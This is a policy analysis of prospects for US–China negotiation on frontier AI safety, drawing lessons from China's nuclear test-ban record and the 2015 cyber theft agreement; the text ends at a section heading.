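# When China Would Negotiate with the United States on Advanced AI Safety

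## What negotiation on AI safety means and who decides

China and the United States are the two leading developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Their governments compete over the technology, but since 2024 they have also talked, on and off, about its dangers. In 2026, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump discussed AI at three summits, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the first two summits produced an agreement to improve communication on AI risks, along with several trade deals.

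By the end of November 2026, neither government had announced a binding limit on AI development, meaning a commitment that restricts what a country may build, train or deploy. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favored at least some minimal limits. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), in *特朗普：有與習主席討論AI*. He also told Fox News that he and Xi would work on reasonable rules, UDN's *川普稱與習近平對AI監管有共識* reported. On the day of the meeting, however, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he had rejected regulation at the global level. Xi spoke in general terms. He called on the two countries to communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to 杨 and 王 (2026), in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, published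 by the state news agency Xinhua.

Three summits in one year brought China into talks but left both it and the United States free to build what they like. A precise account of what the two sides might agree to helps explain why.

### Five levels of agreement

"Negotiating on AI safety" can mean anything from an afternoon's meeting to foreign inspectors in a data centre. Five levels are worth keeping apart, here in rising order of what a government gives up:

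- Holding talks: the AI dialogue that Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set up in September 2026.
- A shared principle: the understanding, which Bessent announced after Shenzhen, that no major military operation should start without a human involved.
- An incident channel, the agreed line through which either government can warn the other of a serious AI incident: the two presidents agreed to create one in September.
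- Exchange of testing methods: each side shows the other how it checks a new model for dangerous abilities before release, which Bessent said in November he expected to happen.
- Verified limits: a ceiling on the computing power that goes into training a model, say, with inspections to check it. No such agreement exists between the two countries.

The evidence behind these examples is uneven. Both governments have confirmed the dialogue and the channel. In a statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's Ministry of Commerce said that a first session had taken place and that the next would follow by the end of November. The White House fact sheet in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) gives a similar date. But two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert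 Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

The evidence for the military principle is Bessent's statement, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xinhua's account of the meeting includes Xi's sentence about human control of AI in general but does not mention military operations. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The exchange of testing methods is weaker evidence still, because Bessent was only predicting it, in a speech covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

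A government that accepts one level may not be ready for the next. Talks require little commitment, and either side can walk away. An incident channel needs people at both ends who agree on what counts as an incident, and a government willing to admit to a rival that one of its own models has gone wrong. Sharing a test for a dangerous ability may reveal what the tester knows about that ability. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* also describes a dispute over access. Chinese researchers argue that nobody can properly assess a model's safety without access to the model, and in Washington that argument can easily look like a bid for sensitive American technology. Verified limits raise all these difficulties, and each party also needs a way to check that the other is keeping its word.

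The commitments are ordered by how demanding they are, not by when they are expected. Trump and Xi settled on an incident channel in September, and the principle about military operations, a less demanding commitment, came two months later.

### The dangers under discussion

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Diplomats discuss two kinds of danger from these models. Misuse is when people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm, for example in a cyberattack or weapons development. Loss of control is an AI system acting outside human direction in a way that people cannot readily stop or correct.

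US and Chinese officials have each raised both loss of control and misuse. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent has named uncontrollable autonomous agents as a possible subject for the talks, along with the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors (people or groups not acting for a government, such as terrorist or criminal organisations). Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun promised in September to prevent the "abuse and misuse of AI" and called for safeguards against AI "getting out of control", according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

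Misuse and loss of control pose very different problems for a negotiator. A terrorist group with a powerful model threatens both governments, and they can act against it together without restraining themselves. A remedy for loss of control would restrict the laboratories that each country relies on to stay ahead. Bessent's public case for the talks in May leaned towards misuse. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that he described a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. China's official announcement did not specify a scope, according to the newsletter aisafetychina, although the Chinese ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had said before the summit that the two countries should check the brakes before setting off.

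Open-weight models make the non-state problem harder. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run and alter the models, and no government can recall the copies. Before the May summit, the two governments were considering attacks by non-state actors with open-source tools as a topic for talks, according to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*.

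Export controls are government limits on selling technology abroad, which in this report mainly means American limits on advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools. The dispute over them is separate from negotiation on AI safety but keeps complicating it. For example, the US Commerce Department tightened the chip rules on 16 November, three days before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen.

The Trump administration now writes "super intelligence" (SI) where others write AI, so the American "SI Dialogue" and the Chinese "AI dialogue" refer to the same talks. Elsewhere, "superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people. The Chinese foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported, but kept using its own.

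### Who would negotiate

Official talks between governments are called Track 1, and unofficial talks between experts are called Track 2. Only Track 1 talks can commit a state, but the officials on both sides depend on many agencies that don't take part in them. The table lists the main agencies, largely following Asia Society's survey.

| Function | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | Xi Jinping and the Politburo Standing Committee | The president |
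| Lead in the AI dialogue | Vice-Premier He Lifeng | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |
| Diplomacy | Ministry of Foreign Affairs | State Department |
| Industry, science and trade | Ministries of industry, science and commerce; the state planning commission | Commerce Department, which also runs export controls |
| Control over AI services | Cyberspace Administration of China | No agency with authority over the release of frontier models |
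| Security | Ministries of State Security and Public Security; the army | National Security Agency; the civilian cybersecurity agency; the National Cyber Director |
| Testing of models | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutes | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), inside Commerce; Energy Department for nuclear risks |

On 6 May, Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that Bessent would lead for the United States and that China had not yet named a counterpart. Liao Min, a vice finance minister, was the Chinese official involved at the time. By September, China's lead was He Lifeng, who already ran the trade negotiations with Bessent, and the two placed the AI dialogue under the same trade mechanism. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that their teams discussed AI in New York on 20 September during trade consultations.

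Asia Society had written beforehand that each government's choice of department to lead the talks would show how it understood the problem. Both countries have arms control departments in their foreign ministries, but neither put them in charge. Trade officials can bargain across many subjects at once and their presidents listen to them, but they do not test AI models.

The foreign ministry still speaks for China publicly on AI and argues for the United Nations as the main channel for global rules. It lacks the rank and budget to direct the cyberspace regulator, the planning commission, the police or the army. The officials who can direct those bodies rank higher. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff and a member of the party commission above the cyberspace regulator, attended the Shenzhen meeting along with He Lifeng and the foreign minister, Wang Yi. Asia Society had identified Cai as a likely key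 figure because he can quickly pass the regulator's warnings about AI to Xi.

### Why a leaders' agreement may stall

Asia Society's main argument concerns what it calls the expertise-authority gap: in both China and the United States, the people who know how to test a frontier model cannot give orders about it.

CAISI has the most testing expertise in the US government, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI voluntarily let it evaluate their models. It issues no licences and cannot stop a release. Its political standing is also insecure. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its evaluations. An executive order of June 2026 created a classified process for assessing models' cyber abilities and encourages, but does not require, developers to give the government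 up to 30 days' access before release. The Treasury, which leads the talks, has a small staff and little experience in AI.

In China, companies must register generative AI services with the cyberspace regulator and pass security assessments before releasing them. But the regulator's remit is online content, data and algorithms, and no Chinese body both specialises in frontier risk and has authority over the other ministries. The closest Chinese counterpart to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks. Some of its members run tests, but the network itself does not.

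If Xi and Trump agreed that neither country would release a model able to help design a biological weapon, someone would have to write the test, decide what score counts as a failure, run the test on models that private companies own, and block the ones that fail. CAISI could help test the models but could not block them. The Chinese regulator could refuse to register a public service, but it would need outside laboratories to tell it when to refuse, and it has no authority over what the army uses. Each government would also want to know that the other's test was as strict as its own.

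Asia Society concludes that a leaders' endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can carry out the decision. It cites the 2024 Geneva dialogue, which diplomats and White House staff ran without support from technical bodies and which did not continue after the US presidency changed hands. It expects the new talks to lead to a layered arrangement, which would take at least one to two years. The arrangement would start with misuse in cybersecurity and biology and reach loss of control only in the most optimistic case. Much of the expertise would have to come from unofficial "Track 2" dialogues, where Chinese scientists such as Andrew Yao have signed joint statements on AI "red lines" with Western colleagues. American officials, including those at CAISI, have so far had little serious contact with that community.

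Asia Society itself says that mistrust and rivalry remain fundamental, so the gap may be only part of the explanation. The direction of causation is also unclear, because a leadership that badly wanted a verified limit would have good reason to create an agency for frontier risk, and Beijing has not chosen to do so. The gap convincingly explains why a specific agreement might fail in execution, but it explains less convincingly why the presidents have not named a limit, which they could do before any agency was ready.

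### A test for causes

Possible explanations for China's willingness to talk include a frightening new model, a cyberattack, the American lead, and the wish for a trade truce. Three questions help to assess them in each case that follows. Did the supposed cause come before the change in Chinese behaviour? Did Chinese sources cite it as a reason? Could something else, such as trade diplomacy or a change in Washington, explain the change just as well? A Chinese ministry's statement is better evidence of China's motives than a Chinese scholar's, and an American official's theory about those motives is weaker evidence than either.

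The May summit is a useful test case. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute attributed part of the momentum to Claude Mythos, a model with strong cyber abilities that the American company Anthropic had released to a limited group. She wrote that Chinese officials first treated the model as hype, then began to worry that their own networks were exposed to a tool they could not obtain. The timing fits her account, but the official Chinese announcement did not mention any such worry. Bessent gave a different cause, the American lead in AI, an explanation that reflects well on his own government's policy. Paul Triolo, in the same forum, thought the summit's central purpose was to reaffirm the trade truce.

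Chinese statements from the autumn partly support the trade explanation. The Ministry of Commerce counted the understanding on AI among the results of its economic talks. When asked about the dialogue on 28 September, Guo Jiakun called it integral to a stable relationship with the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Wang Yi came closer to naming a danger in October. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reported that he said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, but he did not cite a specific model or incident.

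That silence is weak evidence against a security motive, since governments rarely say publicly that they feel vulnerable. Trade diplomacy also explains the timing of the talks and which officials lead them better than it explains why they cover AI. Two governments that only wanted a truce on tariffs and rare earths did not need to put AI on the agenda.

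## Nuclear arms control: what China signed and what it refused

China's motives in the AI talks are hard to judge partly because the talks are so new. Its nuclear diplomacy goes back more than sixty years, and some of the people involved have described how Beijing reached its decisions. In 1996, when it was much the weaker party, China also accepted a limit on its own weapons that other countries can check. The AI talks have not produced a limit of this kind.

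### From refusal to membership

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in 1958, six years before China had a bomb. According to Gallagher's *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019), Chinese leaders assumed that the three powers wanted to protect their monopoly, since a ban would stop newcomers from testing but not limit existing weapons. They had also faced nuclear threats. Mao Zedong had ordered a full-scale weapons programme in 1955, during a confrontation over two small islands that the United States had pledged to defend with nuclear weapons. When China tested its first bomb in 1964, it promised never to be the first to use one.

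The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows five states to have nuclear weapons and forbids all other members to acquire them. China qualified as one of the five but refused to sign, saying that the treaty discriminated against developing countries. Sha Zukang, China's chief negotiator on the test ban, gave another reason in *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (Heilmann, 2016). He said that other countries had written the treaty before the People's Republic entered the United Nations, so Beijing felt no responsibility for it.

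That attitude softened after 1978, when Deng Xiaoping made economic growth the national priority. The United States would not fully carry out a 1985 nuclear trade agreement until China joined the treaty, and China's nuclear industry wanted the government to join. China joined in 1992. Gallagher doubts that trade alone would have been enough. By then Washington and Moscow had agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles and cut their long-range weapons, and many developing countries had joined the treaty, which weakened China's old objection.

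China could join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without giving up any of its own nuclear weapons. The test ban is better evidence of China's willingness to accept limits, because it stopped work that the Chinese military wanted to finish.

### How the test ban constrained China

The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty prohibits every nuclear explosion, for weapons or any other purpose. *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, explains that members would detect cheating through a worldwide network of stations that monitors seismic shocks, underwater sound and radioactive traces, and through inspectors who can visit a suspicious site.

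A nuclear test ban most restricts the countries that have tested least, because they have few earlier results to compare a modified warhead with and so can't be confident that it will work. By 1996 the United States had carried out 1,030 tests, the Soviet Union and Russia 715, France 210 and China about 46. China was also trying to replace liquid-fuelled missiles in fixed silos with solid-fuelled ones that could move around and so survive an attack. The new missiles needed smaller, lighter warheads, which China could not develop without tests. China had also not yet mastered putting several warheads on one missile, which the four other recognised nuclear powers could already do.

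Formal negotiations on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) began in Geneva in January 1994. Zou (1998), a military officer who served with the Chinese delegation, writes in *China and the CTBT Negotiations* that China had promised three months earlier to work for a treaty "no later than 1996". China then conducted six nuclear tests in 25 months, about double its historical average rate. Gill and Medeiros (2000) point out in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* that some of these tests fell in July and August, outside China's usual testing season, which suggests haste.

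Meanwhile, Chinese negotiators made demands that slowed the talks. They wanted an exemption for "peaceful" nuclear explosions in economic projects, and a promise by all nuclear states not to use nuclear weapons first. They also wanted to make on-site inspections hard to trigger, because they feared that stronger countries would use them to spy. In early June 1996 China announced that it would conduct one more test and then stop, and soon afterwards it dropped its main objections. Instead of the exemption, it accepted a clause that lets a review conference consider peaceful explosions after ten years. It also accepted that governments could request inspections using evidence from their own satellites and sensors, which only a few countries had.

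China did not compromise on when the treaty would take effect. It and many other states insisted that all 44 countries with the relevant nuclear capabilities, including India, Pakistan and Israel, must ratify it first. China carried out its last test in July 1996 and signed on 24 September, right after the United States. Neither country has ratified the treaty, which has still not taken effect. China has promised to ratify when the United States does, and in the meantime it observes a moratorium on testing. The limit on its testing therefore depends in practice on China's own restraint and on the monitoring stations.

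### Why China signed

China may have signed once it had the data it needed. The burst of tests fits this explanation, as does the timing of the concessions, which came when the series was almost over. In 1999 the State Council, China's cabinet, claimed that the country had mastered the neutron bomb and smaller warheads in the 1970s and 1980s. Gill and Medeiros think the programme may have been further along than Western analysts assumed. But the State Council had a reason to exaggerate, because it was rebutting an American congressional report that accused China of stealing warhead designs.

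At the time, the military and the weapons laboratories argued that China was "not technically ready" and needed more tests. The foreign ministry argued that China's standing as a responsible power was at stake, and the leadership sided with the ministry. The order of events also counts against the data explanation, because China accepted the 1996 deadline in 1993 and the testers then hurried to fit their programme into it. Gill and Medeiros caution, however, that the leaders may have accepted the deadline believing that China could go on testing until the treaty took legal effect.

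China faced heavy reputational pressure to stop testing. Japan suspended its grant aid after a Chinese test in May 1995. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan protested about environmental damage from the test site near their borders. After France's last test in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. Sha recalled in China Daily (2014) that the United States had also "exerted great pressure" on China. When Beijing announced its moratorium, it said the decision was partly a response to appeals from countries without nuclear weapons.

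Using evidence up to the autumn of 1995, the American political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston predicted that China would cooperate enough to improve its image but would not commit to a ban in 1996 if that got in the way of its weapons development. China proved him wrong, and in his later book *Social States* he examined how international meetings affected the Chinese diplomats who attended them. He describes how the diplomats copied the habits of other delegations, came to care about their approval, and sometimes adopted their views.

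Sha's account of the 1995 conference on extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers some support for Johnston. The United States wanted to make the treaty permanent, and Sha had worked towards this for almost three years. When he arrived in New York, he learned that his government had decided to support an extension of only 25 years. He argued that a majority of members, including many developing countries friendly to China, already backed a permanent extension, and Beijing reversed its decision. Sha told this story two decades later, cast himself as its hero, and misdated China's accession to the treaty by a year. Even by his own account, he persuaded his superiors that opposing so many developing countries would be a political mistake and that nobody gained from more nuclear states, but did not convert them to a new view of security.

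Evan Medeiros's book *Reluctant Restraint*, which is mainly about China's exports of nuclear and missile technology, attributes China's later restraint to both American pressure and a growing community of Chinese arms control specialists. The earlier article with Gill shows how the pressure worked. In 1997, when Washington was ready to put the dormant nuclear trade agreement into effect, China gave written assurances that it would not start new nuclear cooperation with Iran, and it cancelled a uranium conversion plant there. China's promises about missiles were less reliable. In 1988, for example, it pledged to stop exporting Silkworm anti-ship missiles to Iran, but it kept helping Iran build its own version.

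American pressure alone got China to give up some sales, but the limit on China's own weapons came from a multilateral negotiation that almost every other country supported.

Gallagher thinks China signed mainly because its leaders believed that the United States and Russia were moving towards the Chinese idea of a small force kept only for retaliation. She thinks the "learning" and "tactics" explanations both miss this. The leaders concluded that China needed no further tests for such a force. This helps explain why they could overrule the military at an acceptable risk. China already had what it needed for retaliation, though not everything its weapons designers wanted.

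Many of their hopes soon failed. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war, and the US Senate voted against ratifying the test ban. Gallagher found in 2019 that China had kept its moratorium on nuclear testing anyway.

### Why talks on warhead numbers never began

In 1982 China said that if the two superpowers halved their arsenals and stopped testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons, it would stop too and join talks on further cuts. By 1988, according to Gill and Medeiros, it was asking instead for "drastic" or "substantial" reductions. The United States and Russia have since cut their stockpiles by far more than half, but China has not joined the talks.

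*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a white paper issued by China's State Council Information Office in November 2025, sets out the country's current position. It says the countries with the largest arsenals should first make deep cuts that are verifiable, irreversible and legally binding. Other nuclear states should join "when conditions are ripe", but the paper gives no numerical threshold for this. Until then, China offers its policy of no first use and proposes a treaty in which all five recognised nuclear powers would adopt it. China also says that it keeps its forces at the minimum level needed for national security and will never join an arms race.

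In its white paper on arms control, the State Council Information Office argues that openness about intentions and policies matters most, and that each country should decide voluntarily what to disclose. American negotiators have usually wanted the numbers and locations of weapons. *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (Rust, 2025) notes that the white paper may disappoint readers who hoped for more detail on China's arsenal. The white paper takes a similar approach to military AI. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, it calls for human control over weapon systems and rules based on consensus, and repeats China's commitment to avoid an AI arms race.

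China has an obvious reason to refuse limits, because its arsenal is much smaller. The Pentagon estimates that China's stockpile stayed in the low 600s through 2024 and will pass 1,000 by 2030 (Tang, 2026, *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*). Reuters' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard* cites independent estimates of about 3,708 American warheads in 2023 and 5,420 Russian ones in March 2026. These figures come from different years and may not count the same things, but they still show that China's arsenal is several times smaller. A freeze would preserve that ratio, while an equal ceiling would require Washington to make deep cuts or accept a much larger Chinese force.

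China's nuclear build-up also complicates Gallagher's explanation. In 2019 she wrote that China had not yet undertaken a major build-up. It now has, so the force its leaders consider sufficient has grown. The white paper blames an unnamed country, clearly the United States, for developing a global missile defence system without restraint. If the United States built more interceptors, China would need more missiles to be sure of retaliating. That is a plausible motive for the build-up, but it also means China's condition for joining talks can keep changing.

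Even talks that set no limits on weapons have been fragile. American and Chinese officials met in Washington in November 2023 to discuss arms control, but China suspended the consultations in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. Later that year, the two presidents still agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

New START, the last American-Russian treaty limiting long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and Trump wanted China to join any successor. Beijing had rejected three-way negotiations since 2019. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the idea "unreasonable and unrealistic", according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (2026). But in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.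 Xi also called for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons, as China has for decades.

This showed that China had become more willing to talk, but no more willing to accept limits. Trump told Reuters afterwards that Xi agreed with the concept of limiting nuclear weapons, but said an actual deal would be very hard.

A modest limit might still be possible. *From declaration to feasibility*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, suggests a voluntary ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, the figure in the expired treaty. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis thinks China is unlikely to exceed that number even if it loads all its launchers. China could accept the ceiling without giving up anything it plans to build. The ceiling would therefore restrain China little, though it would be a useful first step.

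### Arms control as a struggle

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire draws a pessimistic lesson from China's record. McGuire led US-China AI policy on Joe Biden's National Security Council and had earlier worked on arms control with Russia. He writes that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they think Soviet concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. He thinks Beijing would see a limit on AI the same way and refuse anything that stopped it from catching up, so he favours American pressure first.

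McGuire also argues that China lacks the formative experience of a crisis with the United States like the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Their negotiations had produced nothing of substance before then, he writes, but in 1963 they agreed on a hotline between their leaders and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

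The timing supports him, but the crisis did not start the negotiations. Test-ban talks had begun in 1958, and both superpowers had signed the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent. Although the crisis had badly frightened both governments, the treaty they chose to sign in 1963 left underground testing legal, so they could keep developing weapons without admitting inspectors.

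Beijing saw that partial ban as confirming the "struggle" view. The ban came a year before China's first nuclear test, and the Kennedy administration had considered military action to stop the Chinese programme. Sha told Heilmann that China had lived under real nuclear threat for decades, citing the Korean War and the Taiwan crises of the 1950s. China responded to those threats by building a bomb. A crisis can therefore push a weaker country to arm itself instead of negotiating, especially if it concludes that its weakness invited the threat.

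The test ban is the hardest case for McGuire's argument. It favoured the countries that had already tested most, and China signed it without having gone through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. The military view of arms control he describes exists in China, but in 1996 the leadership overruled the military. His argument fits China's refusal to discuss warhead numbers much better, and the missile sales to Iran support his doubts about China's compliance. The former American diplomat Jay Kimmel also thinks warheads are the closer parallel to AI, because China seems to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating while it is behind.

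### Conditions for a limit

China did not need parity with the United States to sign the nuclear test ban in 1996, when it had carried out fewer than a twentieth as many tests. It had a force that its leaders considered good enough and a weapons programme close to a natural stopping point. Warhead talks do not meet this condition because China is still building up its arsenal. If the same condition applies to AI, China's willingness to negotiate would depend on when its leaders expect their models to be good enough, rather than on when China will catch up with the United States.

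China's record on inspections is better than its reputation, and it objects less to inspection itself than to inspection controlled by a stronger country. By the end of 2024, it had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, more than any other member, according to the State Council Information Office. Those inspections follow rules that bind every member. China has been much more reluctant to open military sites at Washington's request because it suspects the United States of gathering intelligence.

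Equal treatment has a similar effect. The test ban imposed the same prohibition on all five recognised nuclear powers, though it constrained some more than others. China could present its signature as a contribution to disarmament, which would be harder with an agreement that Washington and Moscow had designed for their own arsenals.

If China had refused to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, it would have set itself against most of the developing world, whose good opinion it wanted. It can refuse warhead talks without the same damage, because countries without nuclear weapons direct much of their criticism at the United States and Russia, which have the largest arsenals. Refusing a private American request puts China's reputation at even less risk.

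Calm over Taiwan matters for bilateral agreements with the United States but not for multilateral ones. China suspended military contacts after the Belgrade bombing in 1999, and military and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. The 2024 suspension followed the same pattern. But China stayed in the multilateral test ban negotiations throughout the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995-96 and signed the treaty a few months after the crisis ended. Leaving those negotiations would have hurt China's standing with dozens of countries, whereas suspending a bilateral consultation mainly sent a message to Washington. The AI dialogue is also bilateral, so China could suspend it with as little harm to its standing.

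## The 2015 cyber theft agreement and the unanswered crisis calls

In September 2015, under threat of sanctions, Xi Jinping agreed with President Barack Obama that neither government would use hacking to steal companies' secrets for the benefit of its own firms. The agreement was bilateral and, unlike the nuclear test ban, had no monitoring stations or inspectors. Within three years, American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

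### A threat with a date attached

Obama first raised the thefts with Xi at a summit in California in June 2013. Four months earlier, a report on the hacking group APT1 had traced years of theft from companies to a Chinese army unit, a finding Beijing angrily denied. But Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance came out around the time of the summit and weakened Obama's position, according to *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by FireEye, the security company behind the APT1 report.

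In May 2014 a grand jury in Pennsylvania indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking six American victims in the nuclear power, metals and solar industries. The United States had never before charged known state actors with hacking, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*. Nobody really expected the officers to stand trial. One analyst told VOA (2015) that the charges were "a means of signaling intent".

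In April 2015 Obama signed an executive order that let him impose sanctions on people and companies involved in serious cyberattacks. In June, American officials blamed China for breaking into the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the records of federal employees. On 30 August the Washington Post reported that the White House was preparing possible sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals that had profited from stolen trade secrets. Xi was due in Washington on a state visit less than four weeks later, and *Xi's First State Visit to US* (Glaser and Vitello, 2016) describes the leak's timing as deliberate.

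Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, was in Beijing at the end of August and apparently warned that the summit would suffer unless China acted. On 9 September, Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, the Politburo member who headed the party's domestic security commission, to Washington. Fortune (2015) reported that an unnamed American official spoke of "substantial agreement" after an all-night meeting, and that the administration held back the sanctions to avoid overshadowing Xi's visit. Xinhua, quoted in China Daily's *China, US gradually move to manage cyber dispute* (2015), said the two countries had reached "important consensus on combating cyber crimes". Within days, the Chinese foreign ministry said China would hold accountable anyone who hacked from its territory. At about the same time, the Chinese authorities arrested several people over the personnel office breach.

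The order of events suggests that the sanctions threat led to the deal. American officials had complained for about three years that China would not cooperate, and then reached a deal within a month of the leak. Chinese sources did not credit the threat, but few governments would admit to giving way. Xi's wish for a successful state visit explains the timing equally well. It probably also made the threat more effective, because sanctions just before the visit would have embarrassed him far more than sanctions at another time.

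The promise was also easy to make. Xi had said in a Wall Street Journal interview published on 22 September that his government did not steal commercial secrets in any form, so he could sign without admitting anything. He did make one real concession, which some Chinese analysts criticised in private. He accepted the US distinction between spying for the state, which the United States considers normal, and stealing for companies, which it does not.

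American pressure achieved less in 2018. The Trump administration imposed tariffs, partly over cyber theft, on about $50 billion of Chinese goods in July and August and on another $200 billion in September. China raised its own tariffs in return, and its government denounced "trade bullyism" in a white paper. By November China had not fundamentally changed its policies, according to the US Trade Representative's *Update Concerning China's Acts, Policies and Practices Related to Technology Transfer* (2018). But Washington was asking for much more this time, including changes to China's rules on foreign ownership and technology licensing.

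A credible threat tied to a summit can therefore produce an agreement, at least when the demand is narrow and the other side can still avoid the penalty. American chip controls are already in force, so as leverage in AI negotiations they are more like the 2018 tariffs than the 2015 threat.

### What the promise covered

In 2015, the United States and China agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors" (White House, *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States*, 2015). Both could still spy for political and military purposes. Obama said that the United States did not engage in commercial espionage, so by his account American agencies did not have to change what they were doing.

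Xi's spoken version left out the clause about intent, according to the White House transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). The clause reappeared in the Chinese foreign ministry's list of results from the first follow-up meeting in December. Glaser and Vitello also mention a promise not to attack each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime, but the American fact sheet includes no such promise.

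The two governments agreed to help each other investigate hacking and to have ministers meet twice a year to review how promptly and how well each had helped. They did not provide for inspections or name anyone to settle disputes. Obama kept the sanctions in reserve for past and future thefts, and told reporters that the question now was "are words followed by actions?" In November the leaders of the G20 economies, including China, endorsed a similar pledge.

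### Counting the break-ins

FireEye used its own records to review the activity, from early 2013 to mid-2016, of 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or serving Chinese state interests. It found 262 compromises, which it defined as successful entries into a victim's network from outside, and 182 of them were in the United States. The monthly number fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

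The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The number dropped again just before Xi's visit, possibly because Beijing wanted to avoid bad publicity, but FireEye treated the agreement as one event in a longer change. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups still broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. In April and May 2016, three of them entered the networks of four firms that make semiconductors or the chemicals for them, although FireEye did not see them take any data.

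American officials disagreed about whether China had reduced its commercial cyber theft. In November 2015 the counterintelligence chief, Bill Evanina, said he had seen "no indication" of a change, while anonymous officials told the Washington Post that the Chinese military had scaled back its commercial theft. By June 2016, security executives and government advisers thought China was complying with the agreement, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

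The 2014 indictments best fit the timing of the decline, because they came just before it began. If they caused it, they mattered more than the agreement did. Xi's anti-corruption campaign, under way by early 2013, is another possible cause. It targeted officials and officers who used state resources for their own ends, which could have included military hackers working on the side. The reorganisation of the Chinese military fits less well, because Xi did not move its cyber units into a new Strategic Support Force until 31 December 2015, about 18 months after break-ins began to fall. The new force may help explain why the number stayed low. FireEye thought that American pressure, public exposure and Xi's reforms had all contributed, but did not estimate how much each contributed.

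The hackers may also have become better at hiding, and FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected. When Fortune's *Data Sheet Saturday June 25 2016* (2016) raised this possibility, Laura Galante, FireEye's director of threat intelligence, replied that the company still saw compromised networks but not "data theft at such a volume as before". FireEye's report describes one group that replaced its tools after a public report exposed them in late 2014, and some of the new tools were designed to avoid detection. Another group apparently stopped breaking into American organisations but continued in Taiwan, India and Japan. A third, which targeted chemical companies, changed nothing. If Beijing had ordered everyone to stop, these groups would probably have behaved more alike.

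### The accusation that China broke its word

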